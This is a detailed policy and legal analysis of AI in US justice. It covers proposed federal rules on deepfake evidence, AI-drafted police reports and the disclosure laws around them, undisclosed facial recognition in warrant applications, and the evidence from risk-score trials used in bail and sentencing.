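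Suppose the pharmacist has the phone records, and the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the voicemail is genuine. Today the judge would probably have to admit it, but under the draft rule she would exclude it. The office manager recognizing the voice would not ordinarily be enough to change her mind, so the company would need evidence such as the original message on its phone system, with its time stamp, or a forensic examiner's report on that system. If the company raised the judge's estimate to 60%, the jury would hear the voicemail, and the pharmacist could still tell them it was fake.

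Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could pass the first step if these fakes are undetectable. Capra answered that there are other signs, such as which device an item came from and whether it sits among other genuine items. With the voicemail, for example, the best evidence is a call log, which doesn't require analysing the sound. This kind of evidence helps people who have good records, but it does little for someone whose phone company has deleted them.

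The pharmacist, as the party challenging the evidence, must also give reasonable notice before trial that she will present evidence of fabrication, although the judge can excuse her if she discovers the problem later. The draft doesn't require the billing company to say whether it used AI, and a company that had faked the message would lie about it anyway.

The draft covers only generative AI. If someone at the company had spliced real recordings of the pharmacist with ordinary editing software, the old low standard would apply, and she may not know which method the forger used. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that supervises all the federal rules, asked why the new test should not cover every alleged forgery. Capra replied that generative fakes are easier to make and much harder to detect, and that a broader rule would upset settled law on matters such as social media posts.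 That explains why the committee began with AI, but it doesn't help a judge who can't tell how a recording was made.

Other objections concern whether courts need the rule. Shapiro expects it to encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. One committee member noted that judges have always dealt with forgeries, and that presenting a fake is a crime. Ed Cheng, a law professor, argues that jurors will learn to distrust recordings in general and rely on the witness who vouches for them. Capra replies that jurors would be fooled for a long time first, and that their general distrust would then count equally against real and fake recordings.

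In May the committee decided to keep the draft in reserve. Law360 has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

### Making the offering party check first

Draft Rule 901(c) puts the first burden on the challenger, who often knows least about where a file came from. In the voicemail example, the billing company has the phone system. A 2025 Louisiana law instead requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. Under that law, the company's lawyer would have to ask who exported the voicemail and compare it with the call log, even if the pharmacist had not challenged it.

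This design could stop a client from submitting a fake through an honest lawyer. It does nothing about dishonest lawyers, and a duty on lawyers does not cover people who represent themselves. For example, Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that his wife could cheaply clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse, and that a judge would sign the restraining order every time. The duty also adds work for every genuine recording, so in practice lawyers may treat "reasonable diligence" as just asking the client whether the recording is real.

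Connecticut's 2026 verification requirement is weaker against fakes, because a lawyer who doesn't suspect AI has no reason to start checking.

Judges can also ask the questions themselves. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute advise them to ask where an item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what corroborates it. In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council issued checklists for judges who suspect that AI created or altered evidence (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Such questions from a judge would help the pharmacist a good deal, since the company would have to answer them before she had proved anything.

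### Fifteen judges out of 931

The committee is waiting mainly because so few courts have encountered the problem. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges, and 931 of them (45%) replied. Only 15 had seen a party challenge a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake during 2024 and 2025. Ten of them had seen only one challenge, and the 15 judges together had seen between 24 and 28.

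Five of the 15 (33%) wanted a new rule, compared with 55% of the judges who had never faced a challenge. The group is too small to prove much, but these answers don't suggest that judges who have faced these disputes found the existing rules unworkable.

The researchers could trace only four of the cases. In one, the challenger's expert report came too late for the court to consider the merits. Another was a dispute about a zoomed-in clip, and the court's records showed no dispute in a third. In the fourth, an informant gave the government false audio or video evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors dropped that case without explanation, and the details came out only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

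No judge had ruled on the false evidence in the innocent person's case, so a search of court decisions would have missed it. The survey has a similar limit. It counts accusations, so its count of 24 to 28 leaves out any fake that fooled everybody and may include groundless complaints about genuine videos.

The fakes that courts catch may also be unusually bad. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed in 2025 that a supposed witness on video spoke in a monotone and that her mouth did not match her words. The file data on one of the plaintiffs' videos indicated an iPhone 6, but their account of it required a much newer phone. She dismissed the case as a punishment. She also suspected other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and technical expertise to examine them.

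Better fakes would probably have gone undetected. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, removed the watermarks from 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora and showed them to three leading chatbots. The chatbots failed to recognise the videos as AI-made between 78% and 95% of the time. Specialist detectors may do better, but OpenAI itself has told the courts not to count on reliable detection, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

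Erica Yew, a California judge, believes that faked or altered evidence is much more common than public reports suggest, and she knows of no central place where courts could report it. She may be right, but the number of undetected fakes could be large or only a handful. Courts could learn more by having examiners trace a random sample of recordings from closed cases back to the phones or cameras that made them, but nobody appears to have tried this.

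### The liar's dividend

The possibility of fakes can also do harm when the evidence is genuine, because a person caught on a real video can say that AI made it. Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit that liars get when people know recordings can be faked.

In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa prosecution for sexual abuse, the defendant argued throughout his trial that the video of the crime might be a deepfake, but he pointed to no evidence. In 2026 the appeal court upheld the decision to admit the video. It treated the deepfake question as one of how much weight the video deserved, which left him free to argue the point to the jury. Even a failed claim can take money and time to answer. A man who sued over a fight with casino security in Las Vegas said that a 2.44-second jolt in the footage proved tampering. The casino paid for a forensic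 analyst's report, the police swore that they could not add anything to their footage, and the judge watched the recordings before rejecting the claim.

The committee's first answer is the opening step of Rule 901(c), under which a bare claim of fakery does not affect whether the jury sees the item. That would not have changed much for the Iowa defendant, since the jury saw the video anyway and he wanted them to doubt it. To deal with attempts like his, the committee's note relies on powers that judges already have. A judge can exclude evidence that would mostly confuse the jury. In 2019 a federal appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing tied the demonstration to the messages in the case. Judges can also stop lawyers from making arguments that have no basis in the evidence. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a New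 York federal court threw out a judgment for the defendant because defence counsel had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

These powers apply to what lawyers say in court. But jurors who have seen convincing fakes on their phones may doubt the video even if no lawyer questions it, and the judge will probably never know.

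## Police reports and warrant applications

Most criminal cases in the United States end in a guilty plea, so no jury weighs the evidence and the police report matters more. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, describes the report as often the only official record of an incident. It influences decisions on probable cause (whether there is enough evidence to justify an arrest or a search), detention before trial and plea bargains. Officers have begun using AI to write first drafts of these reports.

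### From body camera to signed report

The best-known AI tool for drafting police reports is Draft One, from Axon, which also sells body cameras and Tasers. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the steps. When an officer stops recording, her camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. Five minutes later she can ask for a draft. She selects the recording, the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether she arrested anyone, and she can type or dictate details missing from the transcript. A language model turns this into a narrative, written in the first person unless the agency chooses otherwise, with bracketed gaps for her to fill.

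Draft One doesn't process the video, according to the digital-rights group EFF, so the draft can include only what someone said aloud. Axon, which makes Draft One, advises officers to narrate what they see during an encounter.

The officer then edits the draft and types her name under a statement that she has reviewed it and believes it matches her recollection. Agencies can add a safeguard that inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until she deletes them. Another safeguard requires her to change between 10% and 40% of the words, though moving words around counts as a change.

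Suppose an officer answers a call about a fight outside a bar. A bystander tells her "I think he had a knife or something", and the AI draft of her report turns this into "The witness stated that the suspect had a knife." She deletes the errors planted to make her proofread, fills in the blanks and signs, but leaves that sentence in. A prosecutor charges armed assault, a judge sets a higher bail because of the knife, and the man's lawyer advises him to plead guilty to a lesser charge. All three may have read the report without watching the body-camera recording.

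*How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a Carnegie Mellon University exercise in which experienced officers corrected reports containing planted mistakes. They missed many of them, including a false claim that a suspect was holding a knife. An officer who corrects an obvious error may therefore still have missed a serious one. These officers had no training in editing AI text, so a department with good training might do better.

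By default, Draft One is switched off for felonies and for incidents that lead to an arrest. Agencies can change this setting, as police in Boulder, Colorado, did. Their chief told the Justice Department's COPS Office that the department decided to use the tool for everything because district attorneys were impressed with the reports on minor incidents. Officers have since used it in a sexual assault case.

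### What Utah and California require

Utah and California have passed laws requiring officers to mark police reports written with AI. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the sponsors of California's law, SB 524, wanted prosecutors, defence lawyers and courts to know when AI had written some or all of a report they were relying on. The table compares the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which contains the text of SB 524.

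| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 7 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Documents | Police reports and other law enforcement records | Official reports |
| AI covered | Any generative AI | Systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation |
| Wording | A disclaimer that the document contains AI-generated content | "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence", plus the name of every program |
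| Officer's certification | That she has read and reviewed it for accuracy | That she has reviewed it and the facts are true and correct |
| First draft | No duty to keep it | Kept as long as the report |
| Audit trail | None required | Who used the AI, and which footage |

California's label is far more useful to a defence lawyer, but Utah's law covers more tools. If an officer types her notes into ChatGPT and pastes the answer into her report, Utah requires a disclaimer. California's definition seems to exclude this case, because she used neither a recording nor dictation. The case is realistic. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) reports that a Seattle sergeant admitted using AI after a complaint that he had written internal reports with ChatGPT and Grammarly.

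Both laws require agencies to adopt a policy, but neither specifies what a judge should do with an unmarked report. Utah's law refers only to disciplinary action against the officer. A defendant who discovers that AI wrote an unmarked report would need another legal ground to object.

### Why the first draft matters

In the bar fight, the defence lawyer could learn from a label that AI helped write the report, and from the recording what the bystander said. Neither would show whether the officer saw a knife herself and added the sentence, which would make her a witness to it, or left in something the program wrote. The first draft would help him work out which of these happened.

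Until recently, Axon's Draft One didn't keep the first draft. EFF found in 2025 that the text disappeared once the officer copied it into her report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had told police that this was "by design", because the company did not want "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Anyone trying to tell the officer's words from the program's then had to rely on her memory. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, said in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast funded by the Justice Department, that one of the worst outcomes would be an officer testifying, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it".

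Some departments couldn't say which reports AI had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a disclosure at the bottom of each AI-assisted report, so it could search for "draft one", and it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Labels therefore help auditors as well as people reading a single report.

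Axon had to change the product for California agencies to keep using it lawfully, and it has since announced a setting, due in December 2025, that saves the original draft before the officer edits it. The setting is off by default, so a California agency breaks the law if it neither turns the setting on nor saves the drafts another way. The agency must also make sure that saved drafts aren't deleted too early. Axon lets agencies automatically delete drafts along with the footage, which may happen before they delete the report. If an agency redacts part of a report under a partial court seal, the system deletes the whole draft.

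A more serious gap is that Draft One doesn't keep the extra details an officer types or dictates before it writes the draft, only the fact that she added some. If the knife appears in the saved draft, it could have come from the bystander's words, from the model, or from a note in which the officer wrote that she saw it. The recording rules out only some of these. Agencies can also let officers generate a report without a recording, which leaves no record of what the program worked from. A defence lawyer who treats everything in the first draft as the machine's work could be wrong, and so could a prosecutor who treats every later edit as something the officer remembered.

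Under California law, the AI-written draft also does not count as the officer's statement. The defence presumably can't confront her with it as an earlier version of her account, but comparing it with the final report could still show how little she changed.

Resch's *Generative Suspicion*, a guide for defence lawyers that draws on Ferguson's article, also recommends asking for the prompts, the edit history and the safeguard settings. It describes a model statute from the Policing Project at New York University that would require police to tell both the prosecutor and the person under investigation that they had used AI. In California, by contrast, a suspect sees the label only if somebody gives him the report.

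### Prosecutors who refuse the reports

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided in September 2024 not to accept police narratives written with AI help. In a memo published by GeekWire, Daniel Clark, one of the office's senior prosecutors, cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who certifies such a report has signed something false, and prosecutors generally have to tell the defence about anything that damages a police witness's credibility. Defence lawyers could then raise the mistake at every later trial in which that officer testifies. An office spokesperson told FOX 13 Seattle that the office did not want an unintended AI error to spoil good police work.

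Other prosecutors accept AI-assisted reports on conditions. Santa Clara County's district attorney suggested that each report include a disclosure, according to EFF. A small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI for reports, and the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution, according to Jones (2026), *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*.

A prosecutor's refusal to accept AI-written reports protects cases only if officers obey it, because prosecutors can't easily spot AI text. It also gives officers a reason to hide their use of AI, since an officer who labels her report loses the prosecution, while one who pastes in ChatGPT's text without mentioning it probably doesn't. Canadian lawyers who fear that a declaration will count against them have a similar reason to stay silent, but the officer's loss is certain. If the officer used Draft One, a prosecutor could ask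 for the audit trail, which shows that the tool was used even if the officer deleted the disclosure from the text.

### Ninety-two supervisors and eighty reports

Adams and colleagues tested whether supervisors, who read reports every day before approving them, are a good safeguard. The 92 reviewers were officers of sergeant's rank or above who had spent an average of 21.8 years in jobs that included approving reports. They made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from an earlier randomised trial, without knowing which reports involved Draft One. Officers had used it for 20 of the 80, according to the ACLU, which quotes Ian Adams's own summary.

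Reviewers did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports about the same overall but lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Yet they approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%.

The accuracy result is suggestive but not strong. Its p-value was 0.038, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if AI made no difference. But the researchers tested six ratings, and at least one of six independent ratings would reach that level by luck about 21% of the time. All six favoured the conventional reports, which would happen by chance only 3% of the time if the ratings were independent. They probably aren't, since a reviewer who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything. The accuracy ratings are also reviewers' opinions, not counts of errors against the footage.

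Reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports less complete, which makes sense for a tool that works only from a transcript, but approved them just as often. The approval result matters more for disclosure, because it means a prosecutor can't assume that a supervisor would have recognised AI text or stopped a weak report. Nobody told the reviewers about the AI, so the study can't show whether a label would have changed their decisions. The AI-assisted reports used longer words and read at a higher grade level, which may help to explain why they impressed Boulder's prosecutors, although they were also harder to read.

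Uncaught errors may also affect how later readers remember an incident. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 432 people.

### What a judge sees in a warrant application

To get a warrant, an officer swears an affidavit, and a judge decides whether the facts in it amount to probable cause. The suspect isn't present and usually doesn't know about the application. If the officer copies a sentence into the affidavit from a report labeled as AI-drafted, she need not copy the label. Utah's law would cover an affidavit drafted by generative AI, since it applies to law enforcement records generally, but California's applies only to official reports.

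Neither law covers facial recognition, because the software doesn't write text. A bill in the Utah Legislature, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), might have changed that. As introduced, it would have required the disclaimer on any record created with an AI technology, including camera systems, and made agencies publish their safeguard settings. An amended version passed the Senate 28 to 0, but the bill died in the House on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy.

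In the earlier shop robbery example, a program picked out one man's driving-licence photo. An officer can describe the identification in an affidavit without mentioning the program. He can write that he compared the footage with a licence photo and recognised the man, which may be true but is incomplete. Or he can put the photo in a line-up and write that the shop assistant identified him.

The judge will probably treat the assistant's choice as independent evidence, but the program selected this man because he looks like the robber. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he is the robber, and that the assistant would pick the real robber 80% of the time. If she would pick an innocent man 10% of the time, her choice raises the chance that he is the robber to 67%. If she would pick an innocent man half the time because he resembles the robber, her choice raises it to only 29%. A judge who doesn't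 know about the search can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Police have not always disclosed their use of facial recognition. Randal Quran Reid spent six days in jail in Georgia in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. *The New York Times* reported that the detective's affidavit attributed the identification to a "credible source", which was a facial recognition match from Clearview AI. In 2024, *The Washington Post* reviewed records from more than 1,000 investigations and found that officers often obscured their use of the software with phrases such as "investigative means", or credited a witness or an officer with the identification.

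### Challenging a warrant over an omission

A defendant can challenge a warrant affidavit under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. To get a hearing, the defendant must make a substantial showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the judge needed the statement to find probable cause. If the defendant proves this at the hearing, the court sets the statement aside. If the rest of the affidavit doesn't establish probable cause, the court voids the warrant and excludes the evidence found with it. Lower courts apply the same approach to omissions, adding the missing fact and asking whether the affidavit would still establish probable cause.

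A defendant can't challenge an omission he doesn't know about. *Franks* requires specific allegations with supporting evidence, so a mere suspicion that the police used software won't get him a hearing. Showing that the officer was careless isn't enough either. Many defendants plead guilty before their lawyers have seen enough of the file to ask whether software was used.

Even a defendant who learns about the search may lose on the last step. Once the court adds the facial-recognition match to the shop assistant's identification, the corrected affidavit appears to contain two pieces of evidence against him instead of one. To win, he would need to show that the match weakened the identification, and for that he needs to know the quality of the still, the list of other candidates and the program's error rate. The judge would not learn these from an affidavit that only mentioned facial recognition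 either.

In January 2025, a Cleveland trial judge in the murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert threw out evidence from a search of his home, including a gun, because police had relied on a Clearview facial recognition match that the warrant affidavit did not mention. Prosecutors appealed the ruling.

### Rules on disclosing facial recognition

Existing rules mostly require disclosure to the defendant, after the warrant has been issued. Washington State requires agencies to tell a criminal defendant in good time before trial that they used facial recognition on him. Maryland has required prosecutors to disclose its use since October 2024, and also bars police from treating a match as the only basis for probable cause. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the program that had identified him, including its error rates.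 A defendant needs this information for a *Franks* motion, but by the time he gets it, the police have already made the arrest or searched the house.

Detroit's rules apply earlier in an investigation. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom police arrested in 2020 after a false facial-recognition match, officers may no longer arrest someone solely on a facial-recognition result or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They also need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they put his photo in the line-up. In the shop robbery, police would have to find other evidence against the man before showing his picture to the assistant, whether or not anyone told the judge about the program.

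## Risk scores given to bail and sentencing judges

Many US judges receive a risk score when they decide bail or a sentence, and they know that a formula produced it. Virginia introduced such a tool for sentencing in 2003, so some judges have worked with these scores for more than twenty years. By contrast, a judge who signs a search warrant may never learn that software picked out the suspect.

### What the judge receives

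A risk score estimates how likely someone is to miss a court date or commit another crime, based on what people with similar records have done. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions rely on for decisions about release before trial, uses only the person's age and eight items of criminal history. It produces separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction sets a second formula, based on its own policies, that turns these results into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release without payment.

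*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes what judges in four Utah counties see soon after an arrest. They see the charges, the officer's sworn account in a paragraph or two, any criminal records they look up and, in some cases, a PSA printout. The printout shows the scores, the nine answers, the past events behind those answers and the recommendation. The judge decides from these papers, without a hearing.

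COMPAS, which Wisconsin's corrections department chose as its statewide tool in 2012, is less open than the PSA, whose workings are public. Northpointe (now equivant), the company behind COMPAS, treats its formula as a trade secret. The assessment draws on the offender's criminal file and an interview, and is attached to the presentence report, a background report on the offender that goes to the sentencing judge. Three bars, each running from 1 to 10, show the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending.

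Neither tool is much like a chatbot. *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), finds that most risk tools in use rely on older statistics, not machine learning. Their accuracy is moderate. In studies of six pretrial tools, including these two, the chance that a tool ranked a person who later got into trouble above one who didn't was between 64% and 73%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

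### Eric Loomis and the secret formula

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. All three of his COMPAS risk scores were high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

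Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Due process entitles a defendant to a sentence based on accurate information, and he argued that he couldn't check his score without knowing how Northpointe weighed his answers. He also objected to being assessed as a member of a group and to COMPAS's use of his gender.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments. It reasoned that he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, so he could check its 21 questions and answers and argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. That answers only part of his complaint, because a defendant who sees the answers can correct a miscounted arrest but can't show that the formula gives arrests too much weight. The court thought that counting gender made the scores more accurate for both men and women. It accepted the use of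 group data as long as the score was one factor among several.

They did limit what judges may do with it. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any presentence report that includes COMPAS must carry a written notice of these limits, along with five cautions:

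1. Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
2. The scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised the question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
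5. Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The justices expected the notice to change with the evidence. If someone validated COMPAS in Wisconsin, for example, the notice could drop the fourth caution or explain the results.

### What the warnings leave out

A judge who reads all five cautions still doesn't know how often a high score is wrong. The notice need not include the figures that the justices mention in their opinions. These come from a New York study that found 71% accuracy, a California study in which the general scale met the conventional standard and the violence scale did not, and ProPublica's analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk, a finding Northpointe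 disputes.

Suppose a defendant scores 8 out of 10. The judge would want to know what share of people with an 8 reoffended, over how many years, and how that compares with people who scored a 4. If the shares were 55% for an 8 and 35% for a 4, the score would deserve some weight but would still be wrong about many people. All five cautions in the notice are reasons to trust the score less, but none indicates how much less, so a judge could take the notice into account either by ignoring the 8 or by treating it as a 7.

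The notice also discloses that the formula is secret, but nothing else about it. The judge can't tell whether the man's score of 8 comes mostly from his age or from his arrests, so she may count his record twice, once through the score and once in her own reasoning.

The *Loomis* case gives some reason to doubt that a written warning does much. The judge hadn't seen the five cautions, but the presentence report did remind its readers that risk scores are not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores in setting the sentence, and the judge cited them in ruling out probation. He later said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on this when it upheld the sentence. He may have been right, but people are bad at telling what influenced them, and he had an obvious reason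 to say that the scores made no difference.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that the ruling lets a judge consider COMPAS but not rely on it. That distinction would be hard to enforce, because a judge could write the same reasons either way. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This seems a better safeguard than the notice, because an appeal court could then see whether the judge had understood the problems. Abrahamson recalled that the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet the majority had refused a brief from Northpointe.

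Critics think judges shouldn't see the score at sentencing. David Thompson, the expert who testified for Loomis, said that the court didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California, and that showing judges the graphs misinformed them. Defenders answer that judges would otherwise rely on intuition. The justices noted that judges and correctional officers had long decided matters such as treatment and length of supervision by hunch or habit, and that Kentucky already required sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents the decision as a unanimous approval of COMPAS as an aid to sentencing, while ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) leads with the decision's warnings.

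In one study that Abrahamson cited, a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed just as well as COMPAS. This weakens the case for secrecy, because if the result holds generally, courts could switch to a formula that everyone can read and lose little accuracy.

### Score, warning and override

Researchers have made three comparisons that are easy to confuse, and they bear on disclosure to different degrees.

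| Comparison | Question it answers | Bearing on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with the score and judges without it | Does the advice change decisions or outcomes? | Indirect, because judges without the score lack the number as well as the knowledge of where it came from |
| Judges with the score and warnings, and judges with the score alone | Do warnings change how much the score counts? | Direct |
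| Judges' overrides and what happened afterwards | Do judges depart from the score in the right cases? | Shows whether any distrust falls on the bad scores |

The randomised trials of the PSA with real judges compared having the score with not having it, so they can't show the effect of disclosure alone or whether the *Loomis* notice changed any sentences. To test disclosure alone, a researcher would have to give every judge the same number and tell only half of them that software produced it. The corrections department could have tested the notice by attaching it to a random half of presentence reports. Comparing sentences before and after July 2016 would be a weaker test, because prosecutors and sentencing policies also changed in those years.

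### The trial in Dane County

Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the court the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of first hearings after arrest. The clerk's office calculated a score for every case, but the court received a printout only for even-numbered cases, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the experiment. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

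Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the interim data. Decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases in which the judge saw it and 69.9% of cases in which the judge didn't, so showing it to the judge raised the match rate by only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in the trial's own table that is the rate for cases in which the judge had not seen it.

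Imai and colleagues report on a similar trial in Utah that covered 9,855 cases. The table compares the two trials, using percentages calculated from the published counts and shares.

| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Released without payment when the PSA recommended it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
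| Required cash bail when the PSA recommended against such release | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| Required cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |

In both Dane County and Utah, seeing the printout made judges about six percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation. Assuming it never pushed a judge away from the recommendation, it changed the decision in about one in five of the Dane County cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed, and about one in ten in Utah. Judges who disagreed therefore usually kept to their own decision, which is not much like automation bias. The effect on defendants depended on how harsh the judges already were. Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA, so seeing it led them to require cash less often. In Dane County the judge was more lenient than the PSA, and the shifts in each direction nearly cancelled out.

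It is harder to measure whether the decisions got better, because nobody can see what a person who got cash bail would have done without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge required cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, or released someone without payment who then got into trouble. They can see how every release turned out. Because the trial was randomised, both halves should contain about the same share of people who would get into trouble if released, so if the judge released two fewer of them per hundred in one half, she must have required cash from two more. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in wrong decisions between the halves from the releases alone, but not the total number of wrong decisions.

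The researchers found no significant difference, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. A judge who always followed the PSA would have required unnecessary cash bail more often. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024 given the same facts, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge, though far better models now exist.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024), the final report, reached much the same result. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released without payment when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group faced a new criminal charge or citation before their cases ended, compared with 27% of the others, and there was no significant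 change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons why outcomes did not improve. People with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates, so the PSA did not sort defendants well. They also estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect advice with a perfect label could hardly have improved outcomes, and the lack of improvement is weak evidence about how well judges weigh a score.

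Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question whether the trial, in which a single judge saw scores in half the cases, measured the effect of normal use. A judge who wants to treat everyone alike might ignore the scores in such a trial but pay more attention if every case had one. The trial could also overstate the effect, since a judge who sees more high-risk warnings, or more mistakes, may start to ignore the scores. Raji and Liu used simulations and formal models to show that such effects could distort the result, but they didn't observe how the judge reasoned.

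Dane County moved to full use years before the final report. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. Those later cases can't settle the argument, because they had no comparison group and the pandemic began within weeks. Court commissioners could still use the scores after hearing the results, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

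### A gap in every risk score

The Utah paper raises a problem missing from the *Loomis* warnings. A risk score estimates what a person would do if released without conditions, but not whether bail would change that. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into people who would stay out of trouble either way, people who would reoffend either way, people whom bail would stop from reoffending, and people whom bail would make worse. Defendants with the same score may belong to different groups, and requiring cash makes sense only for those it would stop from reoffending.

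Whether the Utah judges decided better with the PSA therefore depends on how much harm one thinks needless bail does. The more weight that harm gets, the stronger the case for showing judges the score, because the score led them to release more people. At many other weights, the data favour neither side. This also makes Dane County's result seem less conclusive about risk scores in general, because the same score can help or do nothing, depending on the judge's habits and the local effect of bail.

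The reasoning in *Loomis* is also harder to apply to Utah's paper-only procedure. The justices relied on Loomis's chance to check the answers and argue against the score. A Utah arrestee can do neither before the first decision, though a later hearing can change that decision.

### Whether overrides are mistakes

Older research gave strong reason to think that judges should follow a good algorithm more often. In a 2018 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, Kleinberg and colleagues trained their own machine-learning model on bail cases and estimated that following it could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges in their data released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. These estimates don't conflict with the trials, because they assume that courts would obey the model, while the trials used a simpler tool to advise judges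 who often disagreed with it.

In Virginia, where a risk score became a routine part of sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence fell over time. They estimated that following the score consistently would have meant shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. Judges tended to depart in defendants' favour on grounds such as age, employment and marriage, but their departures led to longer sentences for black defendants. The estimate assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score. That may be too optimistic if judges saw dangers that the score missed.

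Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 bail judges and found that a minority did better than the algorithm. The difference seems to come from which extra facts the judges used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though having such an address did little to predict misconduct. With so few judges, the pattern is suggestive at best.

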